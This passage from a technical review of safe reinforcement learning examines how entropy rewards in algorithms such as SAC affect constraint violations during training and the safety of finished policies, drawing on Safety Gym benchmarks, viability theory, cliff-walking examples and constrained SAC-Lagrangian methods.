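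An agent can learn the critical set by following its preferred policy as closely as the current constraint allows. If the constraint still permits a dangerous action near the preferred one, the agent will try it, fail and correct the constraint. Massiani and colleagues see an advantage in this because the agent doesn't waste samples on irrelevant actions, but the method relies on failures to correct the constraint.

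They tested it on a simple simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. Each run had 20 episodes of at most 10 steps, and the agent started from a cautious estimate of the constraint. With a fixed linear controller as the preferred policy, the agent failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final constraint excluded 43% of the viable state-action pairs, but its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average.

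When the preferred policy picked actions uniformly at random, the critical set contained every unviable action in every state from which the craft could still be saved. The agent therefore had to learn the whole boundary between viable and unviable actions, and after 197 samples its constraint left out only 9% of the viable set. Massiani and colleagues don't report how many failures occurred in this run, so the two runs don't show how many more failures the random policy caused.

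The experiment suggests why an agent with a broad policy needs to learn more about which actions are fatal. On the mountain road, a Gaussian policy centred on 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree will practically never steer at 45 degrees, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has learned that 45 degrees is fatal. If the standard deviation is 20 degrees, it matters a great deal. This is an inference, since the proof covers only deterministic preferred policies that stay fixed. In an actor-critic agent the policy keeps changing, and as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge, the critical set changes with it.

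An agent can learn the boundary without trying every dangerous action. The hovercraft experiment used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that generalises from each sample to nearby states and actions. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues had introduced this learning method in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019). They found that using the unfinished estimate during learning greatly reduced failures, but they could guarantee safety only after learning was complete.

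### What Safety Gym measured

For larger problems, researchers have mostly counted violations, and OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) gave them a common way to do it. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The robot is a simple point, a wheeled car or a four-legged machine called Doggo with 12 controls. The layout of the 18 environments with hazards changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Doggo was designed to stay upright even when its actions are uniformly random, so Safety Gym provides little information about falls, one of the more obvious dangers of random exploration for real legged robots.

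Ray and colleagues proposed three measures: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. The first two describe the policy at a given point, usually the end of training. The cost rate covers all of training, and they argued that a measure of safe exploration should do this instead of relying on separate test episodes. They preferred a rate to a total because training runs of different lengths can then be compared.

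In their experiments, the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. A run of ten million steps that met this limit exactly would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

The table gives their results, averaged over all 18 environments with three runs in each, as a share of PPO's figures. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO. The Lagrangian versions add a cost penalty with a learned weight, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) calculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

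| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

PPO and TRPO received no information about cost, which explains much of the cost they incurred. The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the limit, but their cost rate over the whole of training was still about a quarter of PPO's. Some of that cost was within the permitted 25 per episode, so not all of it counts as a failure of exploration.

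Constraining the agent also reduced its return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero to the precision reported, so it had learned nothing useful, yet its cost rate was still 22% of PPO's.

These results also don't measure the effect of an entropy bonus. Ray and colleagues' version of PPO used early stopping in place of the regularisers that PPO programs typically contain. The agents that violated constraints sampled their actions from a random policy, but apparently received no reward for keeping it random.

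An agent that learns only from fresh data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. As it becomes safer, its training data contain fewer accidents, so its estimate of the danger may get worse. SAC and similar algorithms looked promising because they use a replay buffer, which should help by keeping old accidents for a while.

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes CPO as the first constrained deep reinforcement learning algorithm with guarantees that constraints are nearly satisfied at every iteration. CPO's poor results in Safety Gym led him and his colleagues to work on better ways of adjusting the learned penalty. Later benchmarks covered more tasks and algorithms. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares eight algorithms built on a common TRPO base, so that differences in results would reflect the safety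 methods more than the quality of the code. All eight learn only from fresh data, so the benchmark could not test the possible benefits of replaying old data.

### Different accidents with the same cost rate

Ray and colleagues conceded that the cost rate is imperfect. An agent that is unsafe on 20% of steps for the first tenth of training and on about 0.6% afterwards has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as an agent that is unsafe on 2.5% of steps throughout. The difference between them matters a great deal if frequent unsafe steps early in training would end the project.

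Eckel and colleagues object that the cost rate also doesn't show how unsafe steps are grouped. They compare two paths around a forbidden circle with similar total costs. One goes deep into the circle and stays there for 8 consecutive steps, while the other repeatedly touches the edge, for at most 3 steps at a time. They consider the long visit more harmful, and also less informative, because the agent learns little from it about where the boundary lies.

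Their own measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They compute it as follows:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes, keep the highest of these values.
3. Divide training into thirds, and in each third average the worst 10% of the batch values.

For an episode of 50 steps, 8 unsafe steps in a row give a value of 0.16, and 3 in a row give 0.06.

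In the hardest version of the circle task, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. WCSAC is a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes instead of the average over all of them. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so in WCSAC's worst episodes, one continuous violation lasted about half the episode. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, well above the limit of 5.

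EMCC also has problems. On three of the four circle tasks, an agent that combined TRPO with a learned penalty had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had stopped exploring and took the shortest route through the forbidden zone, with a final cost of about 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Comparisons between algorithms are also uneven because CPO and TRPO collected at least 10 episodes per batch and the SAC variants only one. Taking the highest value in each batch puts CPO and TRPO at a disadvantage, which makes CPO's advantage over WCSAC more convincing. Long violations also aren't always worse than short ones. If each unsafe step is a collision with a different person, 8 separate collisions are no better than 8 in a row.

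They also trained agents for ten million steps on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, an extension of Safety Gym, with three runs per algorithm. The table gives each cost rate, followed in brackets by the final policy's average cost per episode. The limit was 25.

| Algorithm | Circle | Goal | Hopper with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 (75) | 0.05 (27) | 0.17 (15) |
| CPO | 0.05 (13) | 0.01 (43) | 0.12 (19) |
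| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 (182) | 0.06 (57) | 0.72 (265) |
| SAC with a barrier penalty | 0.24 (120) | 0.06 (65) | 0.73 (369) |
| WCSAC | 0.18 (93) | 0.16 (42) | 0.19 (75) |

All five algorithms were designed to respect the limit, but the share of unsafe steps in training ranged from 1% to 73%. None of the SAC variants met the limit on any task, despite using replay. CPO had the lowest cost rate on all three tasks, though on Goal it may have been safe because it made little progress. Its return there was about zero, compared with 26 for SAC-Lagrangian.

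The experiment can't isolate how much SAC's entropy term contributed to its bad record on Hopper. WCSAC is also built on SAC, but its cost rate was 0.19, close to TRPO's, so how an algorithm treats cost evidently matters a lot.

### Results since 2025

More recent algorithms do better on harder tasks, at least judged by average cost. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a constrained version of PPO on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent receives first-person colour images. They report that in 6 of 18 settings the algorithm earned more reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost budget. In 4 of those 6, its average cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

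This is good progress compared with the early Safety Gym agents, which often stayed safe by doing nothing. But an agent can meet the budget and still do something unsafe in every episode, because the budget allows an average cost of 5 in three of the HASARD environments and 50 in the other three.

Yu and colleagues also explain one reason why agents exceed the cost limit during training. If an algorithm always sets its penalty to the optimal value for the current policy, the penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit and then jumps to its maximum, so the agent is penalised only after it breaks the constraint. Their method can penalise cost earlier.

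### Does a larger entropy weight cause more violations?

One could measure this directly by training the same agent at several fixed temperatures, changing nothing else, and counting the violations throughout training. Apparently nobody has published this experiment, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a large literature.

A higher temperature widens the policy, which increases accidents from noise, but it might also help the agent discover safer behaviour sooner and so reduce accidents from ignorance. The net effect isn't obvious in advance, could change during training, and would probably depend on how close the task's good actions are to fatal ones.

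*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained policies in a grid world with unsafe tiles in the centre. A policy that only maximised entropy was not safe, while one that also received a penalty for the unsafe tiles avoided them. Entropy alone gives no protection because an entropy objective does not distinguish unsafe tiles from safe ones.

An entropy term can also go together with fewer violations. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the entropy term from a SAC-based algorithm for tasks that restrict which actions are allowed, and violations went up in all cases but one. However, the agents without the term also struggled to learn in every environment, and a badly trained agent may break constraints for that reason alone. The term was also a squared norm used in place of the usual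 entropy, and the comparison only tested it switched on or off.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, came much closer to the right design. They trained SAC on a pendulum and on Hopper at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 runs at each. But they were studying the finished policy, so they tested its mode after training, and their training curves show return and entropy, not failures. Every failure ended the episode in those runs, so counting the episodes that ended in failure would show how often exploration broke the constraint in these two tasks.

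## Does rewarding entropy make the learned policy safer or more dangerous?

An agent that breaks constraints while it learns may still end up with a cautious policy, and its randomness can be part of the reason. But rewarding randomness can also lead an agent to avoid the only actions that would keep it safe. Both effects concern the learned policy, so more training does not remove them.

### Walking along a cliff

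The standard example comes from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. An agent must cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time, and otherwise moves in one of the four directions at random.

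The route it learns depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning and SARSA are two older algorithms without a separate actor, and both move Q(s,a) towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state.
- **SARSA:** r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next.

Q-learning's target is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, so it adds no extra risk for squares beside the cliff, and the agent learns the shortest route, along the edge. SARSA's target includes the random moves. On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, which lowers its expected return by 2.5. The cliff is ten squares long, so walking along the edge lowers the expected return by about 25, while walking one row higher adds only two moves. The tutorial *Temporal Difference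 Learning* explains that the random moves lower SARSA's values near the cliff, which steers the agent away from it. SARSA therefore learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training, because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off.

SARSA's route is safer only for an agent that still makes random moves. If both agents stop making them after training, neither ever falls, and the Q-learning agent has the shorter route. If random moves gradually become rarer during training, both algorithms end up learning the route along the edge.

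SAC learns from old data, as Q-learning does, but its critic's target uses an action sampled from the current policy, as SARSA's does. The target therefore includes the falls that the policy's own noise will cause. PPO's critic also estimates the return of the random policy, so both algorithms should learn to keep some distance from a cliff if falling lowers the reward. SAC's maximum-entropy objective also favours keeping away, and would do so even if the agent could not fall.

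### Fewer viable actions, less entropy

Massiani and colleagues set out this additional reason in *Viability of Future Actions*. They start from a simple bound. A policy that never takes an unviable action can spread its probability only over the viable ones, so

H(π(·|s)) ≤ log(number of viable actions in s).

In the middle of a grid, all four moves are viable and the entropy can reach log 4, or 1.39 nats. Beside the cliff, only three are viable, so the limit is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Since the maximum-entropy objective includes future entropy in the reward, the squares beside the cliff are worth a little less, even if the agent never falls.

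Suppose an agent can step either to a free square with four viable moves or to an edge square with three. Everything after that is the same, but the step to the free square earns 0.5 less reward. Ignoring discounting, the free square is worth α log 4 − 0.5 and the edge square α log 3, so the agent prefers the free square if α is above 0.5/log(4/3), or about 1.74. At α = 4, an agent that samples its actions picks the free square only 54% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable action picks it every time.

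The effect spreads outwards from the cliff and weakens with distance. Because the agent is less willing to step to an edge square, its policy is slightly less random one square further out, which makes that square worth slightly less too, and so on.

How far the agent retreats depends on the temperature. Let G and S be the expected return and the expected discounted entropy of the best safe policy, with subscripts for two temperatures α < β. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

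G_α + αS_α ≥ G_β + αS_β and G_β + βS_β ≥ G_α + βS_α.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β − α)(S_β − S_α) ≥ 0. A higher temperature therefore never reduces the long-run entropy of the best safe policy and, by the first inequality, never increases its return. As α grows without limit, the policy approaches the safe policy with the highest entropy, regardless of reward.

Massiani and colleagues use S as their measure of robustness, so a higher temperature makes a safe policy more robust more or less by definition. An engineer, though, wants to know whether the finished policy avoids failure when something disturbs its actions. Massiani and colleagues argue that it should, because a policy that keeps many viable actions available leaves fewer fatal ones that a disturbance could lead to. They support this argument with experiments and leave a precise version to future work.

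They also considered counting the viable actions in each state the policy visits, in line with earlier work by Heim and colleagues. But a policy could get a high count by visiting states with many viable actions, even if most of those actions lead to states with few viable ones. Using the policy's entropy avoids this problem, because an agent collects entropy only for actions it has some probability of taking.

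### How large must the penalty be?

All of this assumes that the agent cannot take unviable actions, but a learning agent does not know which actions are unviable. The usual substitute is a penalty p for failure. The agent then maximises

expected return + α × expected entropy − p × expected risk,

where the risk is a discounted sum of a signal that is positive when the agent fails. Without the entropy term, earlier work had shown that a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same solution as the constraint. With the entropy term no finite penalty does, because the best policy is a softmax and so gives every action some probability.

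Massiani and colleagues prove that the penalty can nevertheless get as close as one likes. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action at or below δ and makes the policy's other probabilities almost equal to those of the best safe policy. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions and an environment without randomness of its own. It also shows roughly how large a penalty suffices for the limit δ:

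p > [c₁ + α(c₂ + log(1/δ))] / c₃.

Here c₁ and c₂ depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the number of actions, and c₃ is the smallest discounted risk that can follow an unviable action. Making fatal actions ten times rarer adds only 2.3α/c₃ to this penalty, while doubling the temperature can almost double it.

The constant c₃ can cause more trouble. If the signal comes only at failure, k steps after the fatal action, then c₃ shrinks like γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 50 steps raises the required penalty by a factor of 1.7, and a delay of 500 steps by a factor of about 150. An earlier signal, for instance as soon as a car is going too fast to stop in time, lowers the required penalty. Very large penalties can make a neural-network critic numerically unstable.

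The mode of the policy meets a much weaker requirement, since it is safe as long as some viable action is more probable than every unviable one. With four actions, this holds if each unviable action has a probability below 25%. The mode is therefore completely safe above some finite penalty, where it is also the mode of the constrained solution.

These two guarantees differ greatly. Suppose the penalty leaves one fatal action with a 20% probability in every state and a viable action with 40%. An agent that always takes the most probable action never fails, but one that samples from the same policy has an 11% chance of surviving ten steps.

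Entropy also competes with the penalty. Dividing the objective by the temperature α leaves the policy unchanged but turns the penalty p into p/α. A penalty of 100 at a temperature of 10 thus deters the agent no more than a penalty of 10 at a temperature of 1, if all rewards shrink by the same factor. If the designer fixes the penalty and keeps raising the temperature, differences in reward eventually become negligible and the policy approaches a uniformly random one, which walks off the cliff. A higher temperature moves the agent away from the danger when only safe policies are allowed, but it does so only up to a point when a fixed penalty replaces that constraint.

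This ratio can change without the designer noticing, because SAC's automatic tuning raises α whenever the policy's entropy is below its target but leaves the penalty unchanged.

### The cliff, the pendulum and Hopper

Massiani and colleagues first tested these ideas on two versions of the cliff grid, where they could compute the best policy directly. The cliff occupies three squares in the middle of the bottom row, the right-hand column is the target, and each move gives a reward of -1. The fenced version removes the moves that would take the agent off the cliff, so any distance it keeps from the edge must come from the entropy term. As the temperature rose, the most probable route moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target.

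With the reward switched off, an agent that started on the left went to the top left corner, away from both the cliff and the target. The target squares would have given it full entropy forever, but the route there passed through squares with fewer options. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gain did not make up for the entropy lost on the way. Two of the four moves in the corner only bump into the wall, but they still count as options because the objective measures the variety of the agent's actions, not of their results.

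In the unfenced version, the agent receives a penalty for entering the cliff and then cannot leave. Raising the penalty made the policy safer and raising the temperature made it less safe, as the theory predicts.

They then trained SAC on the pendulum and Hopper at a range of fixed temperatures. In the pendulum task, the agent receives a penalty of 90 if the pendulum tips more than 90 degrees from upright. The reward encourages an angle of 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum. The agent should therefore lean the pendulum towards that angle but stop before it can no longer recover. Hopper has to move forward without falling over, and the penalty for falling is 500 (or 300, according to the paper's list of settings).

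After training, the researchers ran the mode of each policy and added a random disturbance to every action. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure at two disturbance limits: half the largest permitted action, and all of it.

| Temperature in training | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, none | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
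| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Without a disturbance, every pendulum policy succeeded every time, so it took a disturbance to show how much margin each policy kept. At low temperatures the agent leaned as far towards 40 degrees as it could, and at high temperatures it stayed closer to upright.

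The results for Hopper point the same way but vary much more between runs. The highest temperature did slightly worse than 0.8 without a disturbance, though with so much variation this may be chance. Part of the improvement also came from the robot moving less at higher temperatures. It went forward more slowly, and in some runs it learned to collect only the reward for staying upright by standing still, which is about as safe as Hopper can be but fails the task of moving forward.

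This is good evidence that the temperature affects the margin of a finished policy, but weak evidence about safety during training, when the agent still samples its actions. The disturbances were random, so the results may not hold if an opponent pushes the robot at the worst moment or if the robot itself changes.

The training set-up also helped, because episodes ended at the first failure and an agent that failed collected no more entropy reward. Massiani and colleagues point out that this works like an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. It can do so only while the policy's entropy is positive, as it can be at a high fixed temperature. SAC's standard entropy target is negative, so ending an episode early can benefit the agent instead, and the results at fixed temperatures may not hold for SAC with its usual settings.

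Many programs lower the temperature towards the end of training to get a higher return. Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters, because a lower temperature would let the policy move back towards the edge.

### Returns that survive a change

Other researchers had already linked entropy to robustness, but in a different sense. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, showed that the maximum-entropy objective solves certain control problems in which the reward can vary. Their 2021 paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, also covers changes in how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

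For rewards, the result is exact. At α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's return when an adversary who has seen the policy chooses the worst reward function from a certain set. That worst reward is r(s,a) − log π(a|s), which adds least to the actions the policy takes most often, so a deterministic policy is easy to exploit.

For changes in the environment, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst case, but the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward. In an episode of T steps, it is

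(1/T) log r(s,a) + the entropy of the next state given s and a.

Because of the logarithm, low rewards reduce the objective more than high ones increase it. A steady reward of 10 has a logarithm of 2.3, while rewards that alternate between 1 and 19 have the same average but an average logarithm of 1.5. The second term depends on how random the environment is, which the agent usually doesn't know, but the term can be ignored if the environment is equally random everywhere. Nearly all agents train on the ordinary reward instead, and for them the theorem guarantees nothing about that reward. The theorem covers a wider range of changes when the policy has more entropy, so a small temperature may give very little protection.

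Their experiments compared ordinary SAC with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. In a peg-insertion task with a robot arm, they searched for the worst way to shift the hole. Both methods succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only SAC still did so after shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither could cope with larger ones. In a puck-pushing task, they moved the puck in the middle of an episode. Agents trained at every temperature did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only those trained at the highest temperature could handle large disturbances.

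Adding noise to a deterministic policy doesn't give the same result. In a navigation task with penalised regions, SAC's policy was nearly deterministic beside those regions and more random once it had passed them. When Eysenbach and Levine placed a new obstacle in its path, it often found a way round, while the deterministic policy always ran into it. With added noise, the deterministic policy could get round the obstacle too, but it also strayed into the penalised regions.

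Robust returns do not guarantee safety, because a policy can keep a high average return while violating a constraint more often. Massiani and colleagues also make this distinction, and describe robustness in returns and in constraint satisfaction as complementary. A policy that uses many routes gets past a new obstacle some of the time and otherwise hits it, which may be fine for a puck but unacceptable for a car. The benefit of having many routes also depends on sampling among them, whereas Massiani and colleagues tested a policy that always takes its most probable action.

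### When the doomed state has the higher value

In their work on how maximum entropy misleads policy optimisation, Zhang and colleagues show that the same preference for open options can lead to failure. In their simplest example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a doomed one. In the good state, the agent picks again from the same range and gets a reward of 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the doomed state, it gets −1 whatever it does.

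An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state, picks 0 and earns 1. Under the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1, the value of a state is log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)) da, which gives

- good state: log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.609
- doomed state: log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.307

After discounting by 0.99, the two choices at the start are worth −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers to be doomed.

In the good state, the agent gets a reward of 1 but must keep its actions within a window of width 0.2, so its entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. In the doomed state, it gets a reward of −1, but its actions no longer matter, so it can choose anywhere in the full range of width 2, with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The good state therefore gives 2 more units of reward but 2.30 nats less entropy than the doomed state.

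The margin is thin, and the ideal maximum-entropy policy goes to the doomed state only 57% of the time. SAC does worse because its Gaussian actor has to centre on one side, and in the experiment its mean ended up in the middle of the wrong half. The Gaussian actor also makes the good state look worse than it is, because keeping its tails out of the region with a penalty of 20 led to a standard deviation of 0.027, which gives it about 0.6 nats less entropy than a policy that fills the window evenly. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

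In the cliff example, taking the most probable action removes the danger. Here it removes the agent's remaining 43% chance of success.

A lower temperature fixes this example. Below about 0.87, the 2 units of reward outweigh the entropy and the agent prefers the good state. At 0.2, the temperature Zhang and colleagues used in their larger experiments, it does so by a wide margin. But their appendix shows that for every temperature, some reward for the doomed state misleads the agent while remaining below the reward for success. At a temperature of 0.2, that reward would have to lie between about 0.54 and 1, so the agent would lose less than half a unit of reward by choosing wrongly.

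Their main theorem generalises the example to any decision problem with continuous actions. Between a state and the states that can follow it, they insert new intermediate states. In each of these, one band of actions continues to the original next state and another band ends the episode with a reward of their choosing. The soft value of an intermediate state is

α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)),

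where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two bands, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of continuing and of ending the episode. By adjusting the widths and the final reward, they can give the intermediate state any soft value they like, and so make the best maximum-entropy policy at the original state follow any distribution over actions. The rest of the problem stays the same, and with suitable rewards so does the policy that maximises ordinary return. If one inserts such states everywhere, the best maximum-entropy policy can earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem.

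So better exploration or longer training would not help, because the agent has correctly found the optimum of the wrong objective. The theorem doesn't establish how often real tasks have this structure. Zhang and colleagues tune the inserted states to a given temperature, and many methods can be made to fail by tasks designed against them in this way.

### A vehicle, a quadrotor and a quadruped

Their more realistic tests were simulations of a fast wheeled vehicle following a curved path, a quadrotor following a straight one, and a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC did worse than PPO on all three. SAC learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor, where the controller managed only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors. PPO could still learn in that case.

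To find out whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic alongside SAC's own, using the same stored data but leaving out future entropy. They compared the two critics in states where the next action was crucial. In one state, where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back towards the path and braked. SAC's own critic gave high values to a broad region elsewhere, and SAC's policy steered further off the path. In a similar state, SAC's quadrotor applied too little thrust to stay up. In both cases, PPO's action was close to the one that the critic without entropy favoured.

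This comparison is more informative than the difference in scores between SAC and PPO, because those two algorithms differ in much more than entropy. For example, SAC reuses old data, and *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), which tests the two on a dual-arm space robot, attributes SAC's sample efficiency and its ability to amplify rare successes to that reuse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fix, SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two critics on several sampled actions in each state. If the critics disagree too much, the actor follows the one that leaves out entropy in that state. The actor is still rewarded for randomness in the current state, so SAC-AdaEnt removes only the value of future entropy, and only where that value seems misleading. The table gives average returns (higher is better), with standard deviations in brackets.

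| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2004 (868) | −475 (245) | 3484 (324) |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1552 (637) | −667 (233) | 2572 (901) |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 (725) | −248 (45) | 3285 (958) |

SAC-AdaEnt did better on both of the difficult tasks and about as well on Hopper. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for the vehicle, so this evidence is only suggestive. The same change improved soft Q-learning on the two difficult tasks, so a quirk of SAC is less likely to explain the result. Automatic temperature tuning helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor. It adjusts one temperature for all states, whereas the problem occurs in a few critical states. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics properly is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

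They do not condemn entropy in general. SAC beat PPO on three other tasks, including Hopper and one where the agent has to get round a wall. PPO got stuck in front of the wall as its policy became less random. On Hopper, SAC's critic favoured leaning forward at a stage of training when the critic without entropy favoured a more stable pose, and taking this risk later improved performance. The entropy term therefore led the agent to take a risk while it was still learning, whereas in the experiments of Massiani and colleagues a high temperature made the finished Hopper policy more cautious. These results are compatible because entropy favours whatever keeps more actions acceptable according to the current critic, which changes as the agent learns.

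### The same preference in both cases

A maximum-entropy agent avoids states in which few actions are acceptable, which explains the seemingly opposed results of Massiani and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Avoiding these states makes the agent safer if they lie beside a danger and there is another way to the goal, but makes it fail if they are the only way to succeed or to escape.

One can write this as an approximate rule. Suppose a narrow route earns ΔR more reward than a wide one over the whole episode, but allows ΔS nats less entropy. The agent prefers the narrow route if

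ΔR > α ΔS.

On the fenced cliff, the narrow route runs along the edge and ΔR is the reward lost by making a few extra moves, so the agent loses little when the entropy term outweighs ΔR. In the example with the doomed state, ΔR is 2, which is the entire difference in reward between success and failure. The formula does not distinguish the two cases, and would do so only if ΔR included the full harm of failing.

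The penalty is meant to keep the agent out of the doomed state, but a penalty of 1 is too small for this temperature. If it were above about 1.30, the most probable action at the start would lead to the good state, even at α = 1. If it were 20, the same as for a wrong number in the good state, the agent would almost never enter the doomed state. This agrees with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues that the mode is safe above some finite penalty.

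A maximum-entropy agent keeps its viable options open only if the penalty makes unviable actions unacceptable. Otherwise, it keeps open every action that is about as good as the others, whether or not that action is viable. Once failure is certain, all actions are equally good. For example, a quadrotor that has already lost control does equally well at any rotor speed.

The penalty for crashing may need to be large. Suppose a quadrotor can recover from a gust only by keeping each of its four rotors inside a window covering 5% of its range for 20 steps, while in a fall it can't recover from, all commands are equally useless. Recovery then allows 4 × log 20, or about 12 nats, less entropy at every step, and 240 nats less over the 20 steps. At a temperature of 0.2, and ignoring discounting, the task reward for crashing has to be about 48 units lower than for recovering before the agent prefers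 to recover. With a crash penalty of only 10, the agent would prefer to fall. Ending the episode as soon as recovery becomes impossible would help, because the agent could no longer collect entropy while falling, but the designer would need to know when recovery becomes impossible.

The rewards in Zhang and colleagues' vehicle and quadrotor tasks penalise distance from the target and, depending on the task, deviation from the path or excessive tilting, but they include no separate penalty for losing control. Massiani and colleagues did penalise failure, but on a pendulum and a hopping robot that could both stay safe by doing very little. Neither set of experiments therefore shows whether a large enough penalty would keep SAC safe on a task that requires constant precision. One could test this by training SAC on the four-rotor quadrotor at a fixed temperature and raising the crash penalty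 between runs. If the theory carries over, SAC should start to recover from disturbances once the penalty passes some threshold, and that threshold should rise with the temperature. If SAC still fails at very large penalties, the likely causes are the Gaussian actor and the critic's errors, which the theorem leaves out.

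## Can an agent be rewarded for entropy and held to a cost limit at the same time?

A penalty for failure has to outweigh the entropy term, and the designer rarely knows in advance how large it must be. With a constrained algorithm, the designer sets a cost limit instead, and the algorithm uses it to learn the size of the penalty during training. SAC can be trained this way while still being rewarded for entropy, and the resulting agents often meet the limit by the end of training. They usually exceed it earlier in training, because the penalty grows only in response to costs already incurred.

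### SAC with a safety critic

The standard combination is SAC-Lagrangian. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, developed it to limit how far a walking robot tilts at each step. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe a version that limits total cost. The agent maximises its expected return subject to two constraints, a maximum cost d and a minimum entropy H̄. SAC-Lagrangian repeats these steps:

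1. **Act.** The program samples an action from the policy and stores the cost c along with the usual transition.
2. **Update the reward critic.** Q_r learns future reward and entropy, as in ordinary SAC.
3. **Update the safety critic.** Q_c learns future cost. Its target is c + γQ̄_c(s′,a′), with the copy Q̄_c and the action a′ obtained as in ordinary SAC.
4. **Update the actor.** The actor changes its parameters to reduce α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s,a) + λQ_c(s,a).
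5. **Update the temperature.** α steers the policy's entropy towards H̄, as in ordinary SAC.
6. **Update the multiplier.** λ rises if the average of Q_c is above d and falls if it is below, but never goes below zero.

With α and λ fixed, this is ordinary SAC with the reward r − λc. The ideal policy is then a softmax over (Q_r − λQ_c)/α, which gives every action some probability however large λ is. Keeping the two critics separate is useful in practice because the estimates of a single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed.

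The limit d must also be in the same units as the safety critic, which discounts future costs. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) gives the approximate conversion d/(T(1 − γ)) for an episode of T steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 when γ is 0.99. Comparing the discounted critic with the original 25 would allow about ten times too much cost.

### Why the penalty comes late

The delivery robot can use a corridor, with a reward of 4 and no collisions, or a shortcut, with a reward of 10 and one collision. Its limit is an average of 0.25 collisions per delivery. If the temperature stays at 1, the critics are perfect and the actor adapts at once, the robot takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 6)). λ starts at zero, and after every 100 deliveries it rises by 4 times the amount by which the average cost exceeded 0.25.

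| Deliveries | λ | Probability of the shortcut | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 99.8% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 2.99 | 95.3% | 95 |
| 201–300 | 5.80 | 54.9% | 55 |
| 301–400 | 7.00 | 26.9% | 27 |
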